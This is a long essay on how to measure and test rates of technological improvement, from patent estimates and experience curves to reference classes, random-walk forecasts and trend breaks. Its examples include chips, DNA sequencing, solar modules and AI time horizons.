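Most technologies have no long record of performance, so researchers have used patents to estimate how fast they improve. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) found a correlation of 0.76 between a domain's measured rate of improvement and a patent measure that combines importance and immediacy. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) divided the US patent system into 1,757 domains and estimated a rate for each from its patents' position in the citation network. The mean estimate was 19% a year, and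 82.7% of domains were below 25%. In the published version, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the estimates range from 2% a year for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for software that exchanges information across several channels. Most of the domains estimated to improve faster than computer chips consist of software and algorithms.

The patent-based estimates give the best available picture of how rare fast rates are, but they don't show how common exponential improvement is, because the method assumes an exponential and estimates only its rate. The individual estimates are also rough. Among the domains where Triulzi and Magee have both figures, the patent-based estimate for electronic computation is 1.02 and the measured rate is 0.33, while for DNA sequencing the estimate is 0.12 and the measured rate is 0.29. The estimate of 216% is an extrapolation,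 since it is more than three times the fastest rate anyone in the group has measured. The method also depends on how companies use patents. In *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) could match the measured rate for corn only with patents filed before 2008, when patenting practice began to change.

### How growing production makes costs fall exponentially

Wright's law and Moore's law seem to disagree about the cause of progress, yet they forecast about equally well. Sahal explained in 1979 how this can happen. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

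x = x0·e^(gt)

Putting this into Wright's law, y = B·x^(−w), gives

y = B·x0^(−w)·e^(−wgt)

The first two factors are constants, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate w·g. This is Moore's law with m = w·g.

For example, let g be 0.25 and w be 0.32. Cumulative production then doubles every 2.8 years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, since 2^(−0.32) is 0.80. The logarithm of the cost falls by 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08 a year, so the cost falls by about 8% a year and halves in 8.7 years. A chart of cost against time would show a straight line on a logarithmic cost axis, although the cost falls because of cumulative production and not the passage of time.

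If yearly production grows exponentially, cumulative production soon grows at the same rate, so the two stay proportional. Goddard's law then also predicts an exponential fall in cost, which helps explain why it did not do much worse than the other laws.

Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in cumulative production in almost all of their 62 cases. They also fitted w directly for each technology, and it closely matched m/g, the value that Sahal's formula implies. This match confirms the formula, but it isn't proof that experience causes costs to fall, because w has to be close to m/g whenever production and cost are both nearly exponential, whatever the cause. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs may be driving production.

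The two laws give different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If that rate rose from 0.25 to 0.50 in the example, cost would fall at 0.16 a year under Wright's law but still at 0.08 under Moore's law. If yearly production instead became constant, cost would fall by 33% in the next ten years and 16% in the ten after that under Wright's law, compared with 55% in each decade under Moore's law. The database contained too few such cases to determine which law is more accurate.

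Sahal's formula explains why costs fall exponentially if production grows exponentially, but not why production would grow that way. That growth depends on demand, and no market can grow forever at 28% a year, the rate in this example. Under Wright's law, the exponential fall in cost therefore ends when the market stops growing at that pace.

### Ideas that combine, and researchers who multiply

Ideas could also produce exponential improvement by building on one another. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) presents a model in which inventors make new ideas by combining old ones. The more ideas there are, the more combinations inventors can try, so the stock of ideas grows by a roughly constant percentage as long as science keeps supplying basic new ideas to combine.

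In this model, all technologies draw on the same growing stock of ideas, and two features of a technology's design determine how fast it improves. The first is the number of other components that a typical component affects. When that number is high, many good ideas can't be used because changing one part disrupts others. The second is how strongly performance responds to changes in a design variable, such as the size of a part. Basnet and Magee draw on earlier work by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines for carrying power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips that process information. The machines' components have to match one another, and side effects such as corrosion take up much of the design work. That would explain why information technology improves exponentially, as many other technologies do, but unusually fast.

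The model makes exponential growth look almost automatic. Economists who counted the researchers found that it was expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means the percentage growth that each researcher produces. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep an exponential trend going indefinitely. Many theories of economic growth assume constant research productivity.

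Moore's law depended on a rapidly growing research effort. The density of transistors on chips doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a log rate of about 0.35 a year. The number of researchers needed to maintain that pace rose more than 18-fold over the same period. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, so the research workforce had to double roughly every ten years to compensate. At today's research productivity, a workforce the size of that in the early 1970s would raise density by only about 2% a year.

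Research productivity has also fallen outside chips. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and by a similar amount for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms in the sample, though the firm data are of lower quality. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

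Bloom and colleagues suggest that rapidly rising effort may have contributed to the decline in productivity, because a larger workforce uses up the easier ideas sooner. If so, productivity would have fallen more slowly with a smaller workforce, and the 2% figure exaggerates how much depended on hiring.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee report that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in its estimated rate of improvement, which seems to count against effort as an explanation. But that result compares different fields, while the accounting by Bloom and colleagues follows one field over time. Batteries may need far more work than chips for the same percentage gain, and each may still need more researchers every year to keep improving at its own rate.

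### Targets and successive S-curves

Rising effort explains how an exponential trend can continue, but not why it should be so regular. In the semiconductor industry, treating Moore's law as a plan also helped keep progress regular. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, chip makers used it to schedule their research and development cycles. Keeping to the schedule became more and more expensive. The cost of a new chip factory doubled about every four years (a log rate of 0.17), a regularity called Rock's law.

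*Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?* (orthonormal, 2011), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises an objection to this explanation. If Intel spent more than it was worth to keep up the pace, or held back progress to avoid running ahead, a competitor could take its customers. One commenter replied that this had happened when Intel designed its Pentium 4 for the highest possible clock speed because that looked good in advertising, and its rival AMD won customers with chips that did more work per dollar. A target can therefore steer an industry for a time, but competition limits how far the target can depart from what is profitable.

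The same discussion suggests a way to tell whether a trend comes from people aiming at a target or from simple compounding. If growth depends only on the current level, a lost year is never made up and the series continues on a lower line, whereas people aiming at a line try to catch up after a delay. The commenter made the first point about US output, which returned to its earlier path after the Great Depression, but the same check works for any long technology series.

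Even the chip industry's progress was uneven when viewed closely. Burg and Ausubel tracked the densest processor of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild Semiconductor and then from Intel. They measured transistors per square millimetre because larger chips accounted for part of the growth in transistor counts. They found that six successive S-curves described the series best. In each one, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

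Such a staircase can pass for an exponential. If density rises tenfold in six years and then stays flat for three, it doubles every 33 months on average, which is the doubling time Burg and Ausubel get when they fit an ordinary exponential to the years from 1973 on. But density doubles about every 22 months during the rises and barely grows during the pauses, so an analyst who fitted a line to only a few years could find either rate.

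The six curves score better than the exponential on a measure that penalises extra parameters. However, they were fitted to a single series of about 50 points and, as discussed earlier, a better penalised score may not mean better forecasts. Engineering history provides independent support for the curves, since Burg and Ausubel can link most of the waves to particular inventions, such as the silicon gate around 1971 and the use of deep ultraviolet light to print circuits in the 1990s.

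Kurzweil also explains long exponentials as a series of S-curves. This explanation is incomplete on its own, because the series forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart only if each new curve brings roughly the same percentage gain after roughly the same interval. Burg and Ausubel mention exponentially growing investment in research for each new wave, which is one way an industry could maintain regular gains as they become harder to achieve.

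### The inputs to progress in AI

Exponential growth in output is ordinary when it comes from exponentially growing inputs. To show that a technology is exceptional, an analyst therefore needs to compare inputs as well as outputs. A cost that halves every two years would be much more surprising with a constant research staff than with one that doubles every five years.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to do this accounting for AI. They relate output Y to computing resources K and the number of researchers L with a standard formula from economics:

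Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

A stands for everything else that affects productivity. The exponent α is the percentage by which output, Y, rises when computing, K, rises by 1%. They set α at 0.20 without fitting it to the history of AI. In theory, if markets are competitive, 1 − α equals the share of an industry's output that goes to its employees, and that share is about 80% in US research and development services.

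In terms of growth rates, the formula becomes

growth of Y = 0.20 × growth of K + 0.80 × growth of L + growth of A

Computing resources doubled about every two years, a log growth rate of 0.35 per year. Multiplying that by computing's weight of 0.20 gives 0.07, which means that output doubles every ten years. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents did double about every ten years, but computing alone would then account for all the growth in output. Any increase in the number of researchers, which has a weight four times as large, would push predicted growth above the observed rate unless other productivity fell.

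Measures of what AI systems can do grew faster. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 task-dataset pairs, and it doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. The index rises when a model sets a record on an old test and also when researchers introduce a new test, so it partly measures the growth of the field.

They suggest that AI's share of all computing, which they had assumed to be constant, was in fact rising. One sign of this is that the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia grew from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. That sixfold rise would not be enough by itself, because it adds only 0.15 to the growth rate of K, and the formula then has output double every seven years. The computing used to train individual leading models grew much faster, doubling every six months between 2010 and 2022 by an estimate that Douglas and Verstyuk quote. That is a log rate of 1.39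 a year, which gives a doubling time of 2.5 years in the formula. This is in line with the index but much too short for the number of papers.

The formula therefore fits both slow and fast measures of progress, but only with a different measure of computing for each, which weakens it as an explanation. Douglas and Verstyuk also acknowledge that the data are few and correlated from year to year. Their count of researchers covers computer scientists in general and leaves out any research that AI models do themselves.

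METR's time horizons also look different when inputs are counted. The regression on seven record-setting models gave a log rate of 1.22. If training compute grew at 1.39, each doubling of the horizon went with about 1.1 doublings of compute. For large-scale models from late 2015 to 2022, the same estimate has compute doubling every ten months, which would mean about 0.7 doublings of compute per doubling of the horizon. For chips, each doubling of density went with only about a fifth of a doubling in the number of researchers. This does not make chips the more impressive case, because one input is a number of people and the other is a number of calculations, each of which was getting cheaper. A fair comparison would use the same input for both, such as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which is how Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in the US economy.

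## Choosing comparison technologies and testing a rate

Whether solar modules' rate of improvement counts as high depends on which technologies an analyst compares them with, because a module is both a way of generating electricity and a semiconductor product. In Farmer and Lafond's database of 66 technologies, solar modules improved at an annual log rate of 0.10, faster than any of the nine other energy technologies. But transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes all improved more than three times as fast as solar modules.

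### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that an event's probability can change with how someone classifies it. Many philosophers treat the problem as a flaw only in the theory that defines probability as frequency within a class. Hájek argues that the rival theories have versions of it too, including the theory that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. If so, forecasters can't escape the problem by calling their numbers subjective.

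Narrowing the comparison class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. *Multitudinous outside views*, a LessWrong post by an experienced forecaster, uses the life expectancy of Kim Jong-un as an example. The class could be North Korean men of his age, his own family, or dictators. It could also be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, but Kim is the only member of that class. The post argues that the choice depends on a model of what matters, so a demographer and a political scientist will choose differently. Similarly, someone who thinks manufacturing methods determine the cost of solar modules will compare them with chips, while someone who thinks energy markets determine it will compare them with wind turbines.

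Disputes about AI often stall over the choice of reference class. The LessWrong post *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class. It quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that everyone who reasons from reference classes arrives with a different class and a different answer. The economist Robin Hanson replies that forecasters should prefer categories that a community working on related problems has already found useful. A practical advantage of this rule is that if a category existed before the dispute, nobody drew its boundaries to suit the answer.

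The post's solution is to use several classes and weight them by relevance. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applies this approach to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Its most important input is the chance of success in the first year of research, which Davidson estimated using four classes.

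| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's rating of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
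| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

Davidson settled on about 1/300. In the simplest version of the model, that gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, while the two ends of the first row give 0.5% and 12%. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant class. The evidence for the first row is a list of 11 successes, which creates a selection problem, and Davidson lowered one of the estimates to allow for this. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead cheaply into gold, which would presumably have lowered the estimate.

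Reporting several classes solves only part of the problem, since someone still has to choose and weight them, but it lets readers see how much depends on the choice. If a technology ranks near the top in every plausible class, the choice hardly matters. But the classes must contain different evidence. The databases of Farmer and Lafond and of Nagy and colleagues share most of their series, so a high rank in both adds little evidence beyond a high rank in one.

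Knowledge of how a technology works can also override its reference class. *Model Combination and Adjustment* gives the example of the 2004 break in processor clock speed. The long record of improvement suggested that speeds would keep rising, but engineers who calculated how much heat the chips would produce had reason to expect a break around 2005. One commenter suspected that this argument relied on hindsight. Another, who was checking the industry's roadmaps, replied that the roadmaps had included warnings of obstacles at about the right time, but that their clock speed targets stayed far too high until the 2007 edition.

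### Inclusion by rule and the missing failures

An analyst should fix the rule for including technologies before looking at their rates. Roodman and Bye compare AI prices with four well-known technologies, some of which are well known because they improved quickly. This counts in favour of their claim, because fast comparators are harder to beat than ordinary ones. But without a rule, readers can't tell whether an equally fast but less famous technology is missing.

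Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find that measured the same unit of product throughout and ran for at least ten years. This rule doesn't select for the rate of improvement, but it excludes products that disappeared within ten years. It also excludes products for which nobody collected figures, and people mostly collect figures on products that sell. Production rarely fell by much in the resulting database.

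Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used a similar set of 51 technologies. They say the set probably has a "strong sample bias", because the data came from other researchers' published studies of falling costs. Early studies of this kind suggested that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues think this result almost certainly came from the choice of examples.

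A small change to the rule for choosing comparison technologies can change how a new technology ranks. Lafond and colleagues started with the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data but needed production figures for each. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology, had none and was dropped, which lowered the highest rate from 0.84 to 0.59, the rate for hard disks. A new technology with a rate of 0.7 would rank second in the original set but first in the reduced one.

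The missing failures bias claims about rate and claims about duration differently. Technologies that never improved would mostly sit at the bottom of the list, so leaving them out makes the comparators look faster and a new technology less exceptional. This usually makes the test of a rate claim conservative, but it may not if the database also lacks products that improved very quickly for a few years and then vanished. For a claim that a trend will last, the bias clearly favours the claim, because a database that requires ten years of data leaves out the trends that ended sooner.

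*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* has the most complete rule so far for choosing technologies. American patents used to carry labels from two classification systems, one American and one international. Singh, Triulzi and Magee paired every class in one system with every class in the other and kept the pairs that shared more patents than chance would produce, regardless of how famous the technology was. The American class for internal combustion engines and the international class for piston engines share 20,575 patents, so together they define a technology. The classes for image projectors and electrical switchboards share two patents, and chance would produce about nine, so the researchers discarded that pair.

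Singh and colleagues excluded technology groups with fewer than 100 patents, which removed more than 11,000 groups. Those groups held only 2% of all patents, but abandoned and very young technologies would be among them. The rates are also estimates, because researchers have measured rates only for technologies that together account for less than 15% of US patents, and hardly ever for software or clinical medicine.

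### Age, length, units and independence

Analysts should compare technologies at the same age. The price of solar modules fell at a log rate of about 0.19 a year from 1956 to 1980, and about 0.10 a year afterwards. Comparing a new technology's first decade with the later solar record would therefore set it against a price decline that had already slowed to about half its early rate.

The series should also be equally long, because short ones give more extreme rates. The yearly change in the logarithm of memory chips' cost has a standard deviation (volatility) of 0.38, so a rate estimated from three yearly changes would typically be off by 0.22, and one estimated from 36 by 0.06. If a ranking mixes long and short series, some short ones will be at the top because their estimates are noisy. Cutting the longer series into windows as long as the new technology's series avoids this. If the analyst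 chose the new technology's fastest three years, the fair comparison is with the fastest three years of every other technology.

The technologies must also be compared using the same kind of measure. Electricity is a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same product in every decade, although cleaner and safer power stations have raised its cost. Most products change much more. The price of a fixed level of performance accounts for such changes and a plain unit cost does not, so a technology measured the first way will tend to appear to improve faster. Lafond and colleagues add that the series for milk and cars measure performance instead of cost, and that some of the others are prices. A price can move differently from the underlying cost, for example when a company first sells at a loss to win customers.

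Finally, each comparator should add new evidence. Farmer and Lafond removed series that were too similar, but 43 of the remaining 66 are for chemicals. The list still has two series for low-density polyethylene, two for aluminium and two for magnesium. Many of the chemicals are made from oil and gas and grew during the same years, so they provide less evidence than 43 independent cases would.

### A test by rank

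The simplest test of whether a rate is unusual uses only its rank. Suppose that the new technology is an ordinary draw from the same population as N comparators. Each of the N + 1 technologies is then equally likely to be the fastest, so the new one comes first with probability

1/(N + 1)

The chance of ranking among the top k is k/(N + 1), where N is the number of comparators. The chance of ranking first is therefore one in five with four comparators and one in 67, or 1.5%, with 66.

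The test makes no assumption about how the rates are distributed, and a few extreme values can't distort it. However, it ignores the size of the lead. A technology that improves a hundred times as fast as its four comparators still has a one in five probability of ranking first by chance. Bringing that probability down to the customary 5% requires at least 19 comparators.

The test assumes that the technologies are interchangeable before anyone looks at their rates. Nagy and colleagues assume something similar when they treat every technology as a draw from one population. Clusters of similar technologies weaken this assumption. If the 43 chemicals were so alike that they should count as one, 24 comparators would remain, and the probability of coming first would rise from one in 67 to one in 25.

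The test fails completely when someone picked the technology because it looked fast. DNA sequencing has the highest rate of the 66, and an analyst who had named it in advance could report a probability of one in 66. But some technology has to come first in any list, and whoever names it afterwards has shown nothing. The general formula covers an analyst who looks at k new technologies and reports only the fastest. If all of them are ordinary, the reported one beats N comparators with probability

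k/(N + k)

If someone picks the fastest-improving of ten candidate technologies, and all the rates are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that the pick beats every comparator is 71% with four comparators and 13% with 66. Trying several measures of one technology, such as its price, speed and energy use, also raises this chance, though by less if the measures move together.

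The second formula requires a count of the candidates, but nobody knows how many technologies journalists and investors passed over before they chose one to write about. A better remedy is for the analyst to name the technology and the measure first, then rank only the improvement that comes afterwards.

### A random walk with drift

The rank test also takes every rate at face value, although some estimates are much less precise than others. Farmer and Lafond's model gives the missing margins of error. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. In the model, it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

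y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, which is negative when the cost is falling, and the shocks n have a standard deviation K, the volatility. In an ordinary regression, the cost tends to return to the fitted line after an unusual year, whereas in a random walk every later year starts from wherever the shock left the cost. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

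The estimated drift is the average of the m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel, so it equals the last value minus the first, divided by m. One odd value at either end therefore shifts the estimate. The standard error of the drift is K/√m.

To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst takes the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which contributes a variance of τK². The estimated drift is also somewhat wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which contributes τ²K²/m. Together they give a variance of K²A, where

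A = τ + τ²/m

For a ten-year forecast, using 33 yearly changes instead of five reduces A from 30 to 13, because the part due to error in the estimated drift falls from 20 to 3.

Because the analyst also has to estimate K, the error divided by the estimated K and by √A follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With five yearly changes, the 95% range extends 2.78 times the estimated K times √A either side of the forecast, compared with 1.96 times under a normal distribution.

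Real cost changes are also correlated from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t − 1)

The v terms are independent shocks, and θ is the fraction of each shock that carries over. Some of this correlation may come from how the data are recorded, because changes in the yearly averages of a random walk are correlated even when the walk's steps are independent. For long series and long forecasts, Lafond and colleagues show that the carry-over multiplies the variance of the error by approximately (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

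Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts on the 53 improving technologies. They fitted it to six years of data at a time, which gives five yearly changes, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Because the forecasts overlap, standard significance tests would be misleading, so the researchers simulated thousands of artificial copies of the dataset and ran the same hindcasts on those.

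The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but assuming independent shocks (θ = 0) gave squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors across all 20 years. This value is hard to explain, because the individual series give an average θ of only about 0.25, which the simulations rejected. Farmer and Lafond think θ probably differs between technologies and that their series are too short to show how.

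Forecasts became more accurate as the researchers used more past data, up to the 17 years they tested in detail, which is a reason not to discard the older part of a series without good cause. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast over the longest periods, although the evidence for this is limited.

The hindcasts mostly test slow technologies. US milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, while DNA sequencing accounts for 28. The five fastest technologies together account for about a sixth. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much, but few of the forecasts test the model on technologies that improve as quickly as AI.

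### Faster technologies are more volatile

Across the 53 technologies, volatility rises with the rate of improvement:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × rate

The line has an R² of 0.87. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

Because of this relationship, even a high rate is hard to establish from a few years of data. For a fast technology on the line, K is at least 0.76 times the rate, so after m yearly changes the rate can be at most about 1.3√m standard errors above zero, however high it is. For three yearly changes, the maximum is 2.3 standard errors, while the usual 5% threshold with so few data points is 4.3. Three years of rapid improvement would therefore not normally be enough to rule out a technology with no underlying trend. A technology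 whose cost falls unusually steadily could pass the test sooner.

Even a long series leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a rate of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. If the trend continued, the price would fall from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 15 cents in 2030. Their model still gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

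### Allowing for production

Lafond and colleagues found that forecasting costs from production, using Wright's law, was only slightly more accurate than assuming a fixed rate per year. In their version of the law, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost is a constant times the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a shock. They ran the same kind of hindcast but gave the model the true future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

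The formula for the error explains why. With X for the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, the variance is

σ²·(τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²))

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. If X has the same value r every year, the fraction becomes (τr)²/(mr²), which is τ²/m, and the formula is the same as before. Wright's law can do better only if cumulative production grows unevenly, and it seldom does, because one year's output is a small part of the total. If yearly production grows at 0.10 with a volatility of 0.10, cumulative production has a volatility of only about 0.02.

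Taking production into account does little to distinguish one technology's rate from another's. It lowers the unexplained volatility of transistors from 0.240 to 0.226 and that of solar modules from 0.153 to 0.145, but raises that of hard disks from 0.314 to 0.364.

Measuring the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, instead of per year, changes the ranking. The fitted fall per doubling is 44% for transistors, 17% for laser diodes and 83% for milk. Milk ranks first because its cumulative production takes about a century to double. Its figure is also the least reliable, because Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much milk farmers had produced before the data begin, and this correction is largest for slow-growing products. Anyone claiming that one technology improves faster than another has to specify whether they mean per year or per doubling of cumulative production.

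### DNA sequencing and transistors

The comparison of two rates needs only the figures in this table, all from Farmer and Lafond except the standard errors, which are K/√m.

| | DNA sequencing | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Annual log rate of decline | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Volatility (K) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Yearly changes (m) | 12 | 37 |
| Standard error of the rate | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The gap between the rates is 0.34. If the two series are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.24² + 0.04²), or 0.243, and the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear almost one time in five. The 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with DNA sequencing having the slower rate.

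Correlated shocks weaken the comparison further. With Farmer and Lafond's θ of 0.63, the standard error grows by 38% and the gap shrinks to one standard error. With the lower value of 0.19 that Lafond and colleagues chose for their own data, the gap would be 1.2 standard errors. Neither figure is adjusted for the fact that this example uses DNA sequencing because it has the highest rate in the database.

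Almost all of the uncertainty comes from DNA sequencing. With a drift of 0.84 and a volatility of 0.83, annual cost declines of 1% and 81% are both within one standard deviation of the average. With that much variation, twelve years of data do not determine the average very well.

At an average rate of 0.84 a year, the cost of sequencing fell about 24,000-fold in 12 years, while 12 years at the transistor's average rate give a 400-fold fall. DNA sequencing therefore did become cheaper faster than transistors over those years, regardless of the standard error. The standard error matters when someone treats 0.84 as a lasting property of the technology and uses it to forecast future costs. If sequencing kept the same average rate and volatility, it would take about 25 yearly changes, twice as many as in the table, for the gap between its rate and the transistor's to reach two standard errors.

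## Speed-ups, slowdowns and jumps

Sequencing costs were so volatile largely because of one episode. The US National Human Genome Research Institute publishes figures from 2001 onwards for the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds. Around January 2008 the centres moved from the older Sanger method to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel, and the cost fell steeply.

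| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Annual log rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2001 to Oct 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 0.43 |
| Oct 2007 to Oct 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 1.71 |
| Oct 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 0.25 |
| Whole series | $95 million | $525 | 0.59 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell faster from October 2007 to October 2011 than in any other four-year stretch of the series. The rate of decline was 2.9 times the long-run average and about four times the rate before October 2007. A forecaster who extended that trend to May 2022 would have expected a genome to cost about a ninetieth of a cent.

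The break in 2008 is obvious on a chart. Most claimed changes of pace are much smaller, so an analyst needs a test to distinguish them from noise.

### One line or two

The usual test compares one straight line through the logarithms of a series with two separate lines, one on each side of a chosen date. Let S1 be the sum of squared residuals from the single line and S2 the sum from the pair. S2 is never larger than S1, because two lines can always fit at least as well as one. The question is whether the improvement exceeds what two extra parameters would produce by luck. For n points, the test statistic is

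F = ((S1 − S2)/2) / (S2/(n − 4))

Ten models are enough to try the test. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a blog post, estimates time horizons from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. They rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A single line fitted to the ten models has a log rate of 1.71 and a doubling time of 4.9 months, close to the post's estimate of 4.8. S1 is 0.50.

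The first three models are ordinary language models and the other seven, starting with o1-preview in September 2024, are reasoning models. Fitting a separate line to each group gives an S2 of 0.21 and an F of 4.0, below the 5% threshold of 5.1. A constant trend would produce an F this large about 8% of the time. Unexpectedly, horizons roughly doubled at the switch to reasoning models but then grew slightly more slowly, at a rate of 1.34 compared with 1.51 before.

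That result is fragile. Moving o1-preview into the first group raises the later rate from 1.34 to 1.81. The choice of model also depends on the penalty for extra parameters. Two lines score better here under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds the logarithm of n for each parameter.

The test assumes that the analyst knew the date of the break in advance. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best one has many chances to find a break by luck. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the correction in 1993. When the analyst searches the middle 70% of dates in a long series for a change in the average growth rate, the 5% threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to almost 3.

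Choosing which series to test is also a search, so it can turn up false breaks. If 66 technologies all improved at constant rates, a test at the 5% level would still find breaks in about three of them. Correlated errors would add more, because a run of good years looks like a new trend. Running the same search on many other technologies measures the number of false breaks directly, without assumptions about the errors.

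A jump can also look like a speed-up. Suppose that a quantity grows at the rate r before and after a single jump, and that the jump multiplies it by J. Over a period of T years that includes the jump, the average rate is

r + (ln J)/T

If a quantity doubles every seven months and also jumps fourfold once during a two-year period, it appears to double every 4.4 months over that period. The faster rate disappears when the measurement period no longer includes the jump, so an analyst has to fit the size of the jump and the underlying growth rate separately.

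### Breaks in the history of computing

Processor clock speed is the clearest slowdown in the survey by Muehlhauser and Rieber. Intel's 8086 of 1978 ran at 5 megahertz and its fastest Pentium 4 of late 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, a log rate of 0.25. Nearly twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, a log rate of about 0.025, or a tenth of the earlier rate. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, still showed clock speeds rising exponentially to 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap.

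Growth in capacity per memory chip slowed in stages. For about 20 years, manufacturers brought out a chip with four times the capacity every three years, a log rate of 0.46. From 1998, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, new chips doubled in capacity every two years (0.35), and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled once (0.17). Growth in capacity per dollar slowed too. An analyst in 2002 might well have dismissed the first slowdown as noise.

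The price of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories. Prices rose, and Muehlhauser and Rieber found them comparatively flat in the following years. The storage company Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk, paid about 11 cents per gigabyte in early 2009 and about 1.4 cents in late 2022. That is a rate of 0.15, about a quarter of the 0.58 in Farmer and Lafond's data. The floods could explain a year or two of high prices, but the decade of slow progress probably had other causes as well.

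Computing also had a speed-up that lasted. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing became only about ten times more efficient in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, computing power grew by an average of 55% a year. The annual log growth rate rose about 19-fold, from 0.023 to 0.44. Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines covers much of the same history and shows a smooth upward bend, so even here analysts can disagree about whether growth sped up abruptly or gradually.

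These cases show how large a change of pace can be. We can't use them to estimate how common such changes are, because Muehlhauser and Rieber were looking for trends that had failed to stay exponential, and the sequencing and computing series are well known for their breaks.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has made the largest collection of sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it put progress. For example, if a record stood at 600 units, had been growing by two units a year and reached 800 five years later, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is at least ten years and large if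 it is at least 100. It also calls a jump robust if the researchers judged it a clear departure from the earlier trend.

The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Fifteen of the trends had at least one large jump, for a total of 39. Only 14 of the large jumps were also robust. These came from ten events and affected 12 trends. One of the ten was nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Others were two Atlantic telegraph cables, the first intercontinental missile and the Pyramid of Djoser.

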